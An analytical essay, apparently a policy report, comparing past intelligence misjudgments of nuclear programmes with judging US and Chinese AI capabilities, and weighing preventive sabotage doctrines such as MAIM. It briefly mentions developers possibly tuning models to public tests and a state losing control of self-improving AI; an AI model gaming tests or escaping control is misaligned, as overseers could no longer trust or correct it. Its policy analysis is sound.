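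Ignoring losses, a plant needs 143 kilograms of natural uranium to obtain one kilogram of uranium-235. That kilogram is contained in 25 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent concentration, which is used for reactor fuel, and in 1.1 kilograms at 90 per cent, which is used for bombs. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore removed more than four fifths of the unwanted material. An inspector may find nothing illegal in a country that could produce bomb material fairly quickly.

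American analysts could not see the plants where Soviet reactors made the plutonium for the country's first bomb. The Soviet Union tested that bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test on 3 September. But a CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated an older forecast, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. President Truman announced the test three days later.

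The Americans knew that the Soviets were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, but they underestimated how much ore was available. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had also given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. His help saved them time, and the Americans could not have discovered it by counting mines or factories.

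Debris from the test proved that the Soviets had a working bomb but did not show how many more they could make. Even so, within a few weeks the test had corrected a forecast that was off by almost four years.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the facilities it declared. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. Its main method used large electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so foreign analysts did not expect Iraq to choose it.

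When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty, partly because a defector told them about the electromagnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and partly because the United Nations had given them much wider powers after Iraq's defeat. The enrichment programme had escaped detection for most of a decade. Iraq seems to have made only a few grams of weapon-grade material by 1991, so foreign governments had misjudged how powerful it was becoming more than how powerful it already was.

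Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but recognised that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. This helps to explain why Iraq could admit inspectors, though inspectors may still miss what a government does not declare.

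The error about Iraq probably lasted so much longer than the others because Iraq never finished or tested a bomb. British forecasts of the German fleet improved within about two years because Parliament could compare them with the ships Germany had ordered and launched. Britain overestimated the German fleet's growth, while the Americans underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme in 1949 and the Iraqi one before 1991.

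## Whether AI capabilities are harder to read

The competition in artificial intelligence is mainly between American and Chinese companies that build large language models. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous this race is. Kreps explains that outsiders may struggle to follow it because they have no equivalent of a missile count, since much of a developer's progress lies in its data, its private code and its own computers. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, adds that AI will probably have no equivalent of the aircraft filters that caught debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb.

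The argument that AI is unusually opaque rests on five claims:

- Counting a rival's computers does not reveal how capable its AI is.
- A developer can keep its strongest systems to itself.
- Even the developer cannot measure its own systems well.
- A rival can copy a capability, or make a sudden advance, within months.
- Nobody knows how much a better model would add to a state's economic or military power.

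All five contain some truth. They are more convincing about where a rival is heading than about where it stands now.

### Computing power as a guide to capability

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

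Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they had not expected DeepSeek's R1, according to a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

The alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model is weaker evidence than it seems that AI capabilities are hard to read. DeepSeek had released an earlier model, V3, in late December 2024, and anyone could download it. Officials who overlooked V3 misjudged DeepSeek, but not because DeepSeek had hidden it. The comparison with Sputnik also weakens the case for alarm, because Sputnik did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Similarly, R1 proved that a Chinese company could build a strong model cheaply, but not that China had caught up.

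R1 did show how poorly computing power, or compute, can predict capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scores 139.3, and Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later, scores 138.7. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost 90 times as many.

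Neither figure includes the computing a model does while answering a question. "Reasoning" models, of which R1 was an early example, do a lot of this. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that such models can gain new abilities without another training run, so an observer who watches only for large training runs may miss these gains.

Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points more than the GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute. Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every 14 months, a developer needs about 30 per cent as much after two years, but if it halves every five months, the developer needs less than 4 per cent. An analyst who counted a rival's chips correctly could therefore still be wrong by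 a factor of eight about how much compute the rival needs to reach that level.

Still, large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips, a lot of electricity and months of coordination. Daley notes that they can leave evidence before the model is finished. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site of that size can run roughly 470,000 to 630,000 chips.

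Such a calculation shows how much training a rival could do there at most, but not how the rival will use the chips, since the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers. In a hypothetical case from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The American bomber forecasts made a similar mistake by assuming that the Soviet Union would build as many bombers as it could.

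### Systems that developers do not release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Outside mathematicians could check the proofs but could not test the model, and they learned what it could do only when OpenAI chose to tell them.

Secret systems also distort comparisons between countries. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. Companies may hold a model back for safety, for profit or to keep an advantage over competitors. Major developers are also disclosing less about training data and model size, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The commentary reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40.

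But companies need to publicise their models to attract customers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) to remain fairly public. They define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work. Staff can also spread information when they change jobs or talk to friends. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists San Francisco house parties among the ways that ideas can reach Chinese laboratories.

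Most leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models. Weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and test it. The Soviet Union did not give American intelligence agencies its missiles to test.

A delay between building a model and releasing it still matters when progress is fast. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if a company keeps a model secret for six months, outsiders will judge the company by a system about 7 points weaker than its best. That is nearly as large as the 8-point gap Epoch measured between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

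Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible civilian industry might hide military work on the same systems. Commercial openness could also end if a government took over its leading laboratories, because they would no longer need to reveal their work to attract customers.

The United States and China may not be equally able to judge each other's AI capabilities. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese spies have the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, whereas Chinese companies have close ties to a state with extensive surveillance powers. But China has at least a dozen American laboratories to watch, and their best models are usually closed.

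### How well developers can measure their own models

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider them robust, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

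The software around a model can affect its measured capability as much as the method of analysis does. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people can solve every problem. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information. In 1961 American agencies agreed on how to count a Soviet launcher, even though they disagreed about how many there were.

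If a developer does not know how capable its system is, its government has no private information to reveal. Inspectors could visit the laboratory and learn only that its staff were also unsure. Shared uncertainty is less of an obstacle to a bargain than private information, but it makes it hard for either government to correct the other's exaggerated fears.

Governments may have to act on claims they cannot check. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about Chinese and American AI programmes, players learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI, and they had to judge whether the technical claims behind a Chinese programme's timetable were true. A real government would face the same problem, and the company making the claim might be seeking government money.

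Combining many tests gives steadier results than relying on one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models like pupils sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a three in four chance if its ability is higher by 1.1. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a strange result on one test has a limited effect. It then converts abilities to a points scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point gap is much larger than those margins, so there is little doubt that GPT-5.5 is stronger overall.

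Epoch's comparisons have also been steady. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both score nearly two points higher in a 2026 edition of its index than in an earlier one, but the gap between them narrowed only from 7.4 points to 7.3.

An overall score can nevertheless hide the ability that a military planner cares about, because it averages that ability with others. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's 100 per cent. On a set of hacking problems, which matter more to someone worried about cyberattacks, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

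### Copying, theft and sudden advances

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, yet the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Copying is part of the explanation. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and can adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work.

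ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the difference in compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets China recover roughly half of it. The two estimates are probably not independent, since ChinaTalk drew on the institute's work.

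If they are roughly right, compute is a better guide than the comparison between R1 and Grok 3 suggests, but only for an analyst who also knows how much the rival is copying. China's progress would also depend partly on American choices. If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have fewer models to learn from. The true gap between the two countries might then change little, although outsiders would see less of what either could do.

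Theft could shift the balance of power faster. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage judges that leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their systems. A state that stole a finished model would gain its abilities without a training run that others could detect, just as the secrets Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union left no trace in its mines or factories. The state would still need enough compute to run the model widely, which is one reason to keep counting chips.

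AI Frontiers predicts that progress will come in spurts that leave rivals little time to notice. Epoch's data are somewhat reassuring, because the best scores have risen almost in a straight line since September 2024, and an observer can extend that line to make a reasonable guess about the next few months.

Yet the slope of the line depends on a change of method, the introduction of reasoning models. Epoch reports a rise of 14 points a year since the first of these models, but only 6 points a year for models that do not use the technique. A forecast at the slower rate would have been 8 points too low after a year. A steady trend at the frontier also does not show how far behind a particular country is. Since 2023, the Chinese lag on Epoch's index has varied between 4 and 14 months.

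False alarms can be short-lived, at least for models that outsiders can use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and two days later Axios published *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). On 23 July, the British and American government institutes that test AI published their results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

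The assessment was preliminary and covered only one field. Even so, the two governments had useful evidence within a week because Moonshot had released the model, whereas the missile gap lasted almost four years.

### From better models to military power

A government that measured a rival's models perfectly would still have to work out what they could do in a war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. The paper also allows that AGI might arrive gradually, without an event that outsiders could observe.

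Experts disagree widely about how much advanced AI would shift power. The Modern War Institute quotes a claim that a country with sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) might have as overwhelming an advantage as the conquistadors had over the Aztecs. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. He argues that nobody could rehearse such a complicated attack in realistic conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks.

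Suppose two advisers agree that a rival will build AGI first. One thinks this will raise the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.55, and the other thinks it will raise it to 0.95. Whether they should fear a power shift depends on which adviser is right, and better intelligence about the rival's laboratories would not settle that.

Conversion usually takes time, however, and other states can watch much of it. The Modern War Institute cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on technologies, such as electricity, that took years or decades to spread through an economy. The ability to absorb a technology often mattered more than inventing it. A RAND report on lasting economic leads similarly argues that a country would have to deploy AI widely and reinvest the gains to turn a head start into dominance. Armies that adopt AI have to buy equipment, retrain troops and hold exercises,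 and a rival could observe many of these steps even if it knew little about the model itself.

This reassurance is weakest for cyberattacks, where the model is almost the weapon itself. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on its own in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders and the testers had built in a route for the attacker. Drones are also difficult, because military and civilian drones are so alike that seeing more of them may not reveal how many are for war.

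### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lagged behind American models varied with who made them. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own test results made the model look about as good as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at about 3 to 6 months, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. CAISI's own tests put it at about eight months.

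Some comparisons suggest almost no lag. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The main estimates are:

| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
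| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the leading models, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models in general | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and the best American models at hacking, July 2026 | 17 steps against 28.5, with no figure in months |
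| Stanford, reported by Business Today | Top Chinese and American models, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on nine tests, which it chose before seeing the results, and developers had no access to two of them. On the three mathematics tests, V4 Pro finished within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Epoch has also seen evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Epoch's figure of four months is therefore probably too low.

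The measured lag also depends on how researchers define it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models weeks or months apart and that two models rarely have exactly the same score. A researcher can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or draw smooth lines through both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

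The same index gives different estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leaders, depending on the method. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader was significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and the open-weight model had to come out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the older leader's, the lag is six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months.

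These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap because the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch's data for those months were Chinese, but they aren't the same, since some Chinese companies keep strong models closed.

The 2.7 per cent gap is hard to interpret. Heffernan says it comes from a ranking based on which answers people prefer, in which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. If the ranking works like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap has no clear meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any model. People may also like two models' answers equally well when only one of the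 models could break into a computer network. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record.

None of these estimates covers systems that developers keep secret. China's true lag is longer than the public one if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are, and shorter if the reverse is true. The estimates also leave out how many copies of a model each country can run and what its armed forces do with them. The number of copies depends partly on running costs. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which offsets a small part of China's shortage of chips.

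The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on their developers. In the spring, CFR wrote that American companies' use of AI in their own research might widen the country's lead.

Outside testers' estimates for publicly visible models mostly fall between four and eight months, a narrow range compared with the errors in estimates of the missile gap.

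People may disbelieve even good estimates. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently tested behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian thinks many are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock and suspect China has an advantage that the tests missed. They also tend to mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. The suspicion of a missed advantage is not absurd, since secret systems do exist, and testing public models cannot remove it.

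### Industrial, nuclear and AI power compared

A published AI model is easier to judge than a Soviet missile was in 1960, because other governments can run it themselves. They know much less about unreleased models and military uses of AI. These resemble a nuclear programme before its first test, though there may never be a comparable test that shows other governments how capable the AI is.

A rival's future AI capabilities are harder to judge than its current ones. Observers can use a half-built data centre to estimate how much compute a rival will have, much as they could use Soviet launch sites in 1961 to estimate future missile numbers. But they can't tell from the building how efficiently the rival will use that compute, or whether it will copy a better model before construction is finished. The trend in test scores helps with forecasting only while it continues, and nobody can know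 in advance how long that will be.

Earlier forecasts were also poor, so forecasts of AI capabilities need not be very accurate to match them. The most distinctive difficulty with AI is the last of the five tests. Governments do not yet know what the best AI model would do for an army, whereas they knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city even when they did not know who would have one. The table applies the five tests to all three kinds of power, with AI as it stood in late 2026.

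| Test | Matters most for | Industrial power | Nuclear power | AI power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count the inputs? | Trajectory | Mostly, from published output and visible shipyards | Partly, since states can hide ore supplies and enrichment plants | Partly: large data centres, but not algorithms, data or copying |
| Do inputs predict performance? | Trajectory | Roughly, though Britain misjudged German building times | Fairly well for bomb material, less well for the date of a bomb or the number of missiles | Poorly, unless analysts can also judge efficiency and copying |
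| Does the finished capability show itself? | Present strength | Yes, for large weapons such as warships | A test reveals a bomb, but not the size of the arsenal | Yes for released models, no for secret ones |
| How fast can it change? | Trajectory | Over years | Slowly during preparation, then suddenly when a weapon works | Within months, or at once through theft |
| Do governments understand its military value? | Both | Roughly, until a war tests it | Well for a single bomb | Poorly, with hacking the clearest case so far |
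| **Present strength overall** | | Fairly easy to judge | Hard before a test, easier once satellites could count launchers | Fairly easy for public models, hard for secret models and military uses |
| **Trajectory overall** | | Fair for a few years ahead | Often badly wrong | Fair for some months while trends hold, poor beyond that |

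## Whether misread AI progress could lead to an attack, and whether verification would help

A government that overrates a rival's AI programme has little reason to attack it unless it also expects the rival's advantage to be large and lasting, thinks an attack would work, and is willing to risk escalation. A simple condition shows how these judgments combine. Let L be what the state would lose if its rival gained the advantage, h the probability that the rival is close to gaining it, w the probability that an attack would prevent this, and C the cost of attacking, including the danger of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

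h × w × L > C

Suppose the state would lose everything in dispute if the rival gained its advantage (L = 1), and that an attack would bring a loss of 0.2 and have an 80% chance of success. The state should attack if h is above 0.25. If the chance of success is only 30%, h has to be above two thirds. If the state would lose only 0.2 from the rival's advantage (L = 0.2), it should not attack even if h is 1.

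The condition leaves out other responses, such as arming, bargaining or copying the rival's models, but it shows how small errors in each judgment can compound into a large one. If leaders overstate h, w and L by a quarter each, the benefit of attacking looks almost twice as large as it is. One error may also lead to another, as Jervis suspected of leaders who expect their state to decline. A government that thought it was losing an AI race might talk itself into believing that sabotage would work.

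In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Even if no AI system could ever disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it feared its rival was about to build one that could.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

A state might attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first, or it might get AGI first and attack to keep others from following. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

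The condition above suggests some reasons for this ranking. A state that already had AGI could use it to plan and carry out an attack, which might raise w and lower C. It would also know that AGI was possible and what it was worth. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act earlier, while its experts still disagreed about whether the rival's project would succeed and whether success would matter.

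The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, an obvious precedent that suggests a country leading in AI would not attack either. But American leaders expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. A country with AGI could not expect a long lead if its rival was publicly known to be a few months behind. Its most dangerous error would be to overestimate how fast the rival was catching up. Many Americans already describe China as level with or ahead of the United States in AI, though it trails on tests.

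Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is a judgement based on scenarios, because nobody has yet fought a war over AI. It also depends on their premise that AGI would radically change the balance of power.

Some American analysts want the government to think about such attacks in advance. Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, has proposed that the United States study intervention against China. A Chinese official who heard of such a study might reasonably think an attack had become more likely, even though the study would not commit the United States to one.

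### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for attacks on AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an entrepreneur. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Since every leading project is vulnerable to sabotage, each government should expect a reckless bid for dominance to fail, which may deter it from trying. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

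MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters two nuclear powers because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a threatening project before it succeeded rather than retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this preemption, but it is closer to what Levy calls prevention.

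A state might begin sabotage by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This escalation ladder is meant to give the rival a chance to back down at each step. The proposal also asks governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate, to build data centres away from cities, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival becomes alarmed.

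Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A state that achieved this might advance so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason to object.

A state needs less suspicion to justify an attack that would do it little harm. If covert sabotage reduced a state's payoff by only 0.02 and worked three times in ten, it would be worthwhile whenever h was above about 7 per cent. Under MAIM, governments might therefore act on much weaker evidence than they would need for war. They would make more mistakes, but each would be less destructive, and the result would depend on whether the victims retaliated. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, preventive war is more likely to hit a state that is not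 arming when the war would do the attacker less harm.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, published by AI Frontiers, is that it requires governments to see what their rivals are doing, and they often cannot. A false alarm could lead a state to sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation, while a missed breakthrough could let a rival win the race before anyone responded. Arnold expects frightened governments to risk acting on a false alarm because they might never recover from missing a breakthrough.

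Better spying might not solve the problem. An agent inside a rival laboratory who can report on its progress can usually steal its methods too, so the laboratory has good reason to assume that any spy will do so. Each side would also have an incentive to spread false information that made its own programme look slow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that AI tools will eventually help with verification, but Arnold points out that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

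Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first, but this part of his argument is less convincing. In Fearon's story of two gunslingers, whoever shoots first survives because the other can no longer shoot. But destroying a rival's data centre would not usually destroy its missiles or disable its hackers, so it could still retaliate. The spiral would be a serious danger only if the first attack also removed the rival's ability to retaliate, or if a delay of a few weeks decided the AI race.

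Hendrycks and Khoja accept that false alarms and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say the race to superintelligence creates these problems with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because governments would spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks even if nobody had written *Superintelligence Strategy*. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response could still make governments quicker to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to want this when they predict that international norms will come to accept sabotage.

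### Red lines and delays

A red line is a limit that a state announces in advance, threatening to respond if a rival crosses it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM has no red line a government could enforce. Three of the seven conditions it lists for successful deterrence concern red lines. The state must be able to communicate the limit clearly and detect violations, and the rival must be unable to reach the feared result without crossing the limit.

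Fully automated AI research does badly on all three. Models already help with research and will probably take over more of it gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it becomes fully automated. A rival can also improve a finished model with better software and further training. Even the model's developers cannot predict how capable it will become, and a foreign intelligence agency is in a worse position to do so. By the time a government was sure that its rival had automated AI research, it might have very little time left to act.

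MIRI also argues that the plan for verification is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. But the threat is supposed to apply only once the rival crosses a red line, and the state may need inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. The state could threaten other targets to obtain inspections, but this would be blackmail over projects that might be harmless.

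Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact limit. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to react.

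The power grid is an imperfect comparison because vague limits are easier to enforce when everyone can see the behaviour they cover. Both governments would know that a blackout had happened, even if they disagreed about how to respond. But the start of automated AI research might be visible only to the laboratory doing it.

Sabotage might also achieve less than the saboteur hopes. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but didn't stop them. A government that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay of a few months. To deter it,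 the other side would have to threaten much broader damage, with a much higher risk of war.

An attack could also make the next misjudgment more likely by leading the target to hide its work. Iraq began its secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its reactor. Large data centres are harder to conceal than the electromagnets Iraq used, but a state whose visible projects kept failing would have good reason to disperse and hide what it could.

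Hendrycks and Khoja think delay would be valuable anyway, because MAIM would force an aggressive state to spend money on protection, steer it towards less risky methods and buy time for a more reliable agreement. They add that if the state kept hardening its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would have ample evidence of its belligerent intentions. This last claim is weak, because a state whose rivals openly threaten sabotage has reason to protect its data centres whatever it plans to do with them. Hardening would be good evidence of aggression only if peaceful states rarely did it.

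MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because other states can observe both and so detect violations more easily. This would also prohibit much harmless work. MIRI accepts that because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, but a government that wanted the economic benefits of AI might not accept it.

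### What nuclear weapons change

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, perhaps by overcoming nuclear deterrence. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that this is unlikely. If he is right, then L, at least for a state with nuclear weapons, is much smaller than people who fear a decisive AI lead believe.

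Fearon infers from the example of North Korea that even if AGI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The enormous American advantage in wealth and weapons has not noticeably helped the United States change North Korea's behaviour.

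To escape this limit, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from arriving. The first is hard because, as discussed earlier, a disarming strike is difficult to rehearse. Fearon thinks the second is even harder, because a nuclear weapon does not have to travel on a missile. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into the rival's ports on underwater drones. Concern about American missile defence seems to be part of why Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

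Fearon also argues that there are limits to what AGI could know. If a general decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out. He thinks analysts who credit AGI with any power they can imagine leave no basis for choosing a policy, because no policy could protect against a weapon that is assumed to defeat every defence.

The threat of nuclear retaliation reduces what a state stands to lose from a rival's lead and makes it more dangerous to attack that rival's laboratories. Fearon therefore sees no case for preventive attacks or a panicked arms race. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists to make biological or chemical weapons.

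Fearon acknowledges that the argument has limits. He does not claim that nuclear weapons would protect every piece of territory a state cares about. An AI lead might help China attack Taiwan, for example, and such a crisis could still escalate. He compares these contests to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, so the side that cares more may prevail over the side with the stronger army. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally have less protection.

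A modest improvement in a state's ability to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons could also be dangerous in a crisis. The rival might fear a first strike, and the state might fear that the rival would launch early to avoid losing its weapons. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike in peacetime is unlikely, but he does not rule out this mutual fear. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

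Fearon's argument seems stronger than the case for rapid and total dominance, because a defender needs only a few surviving weapons while an attacker has to find them all. But Mueller's point about perception applies here too. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay is evidence that some well-informed people take the possible loss of nuclear deterrence seriously, and a government that shared their view could act on it.

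### A long race or a fast one

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which kind of race is most likely to lead to a mistaken attack. Kreps sees the danger in a long period when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody can tell how close a rival is. She wrote in 2025 that full AGI might be 15 to 30 years away. A quicker and more visible race would shorten that period of uncertainty, and she thinks AGI might later help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

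Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The balance between competitors could then change within weeks, whereas the nuclear powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up channels of communication. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, making accidents and theft more likely. He also fears "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than commanders can intervene.

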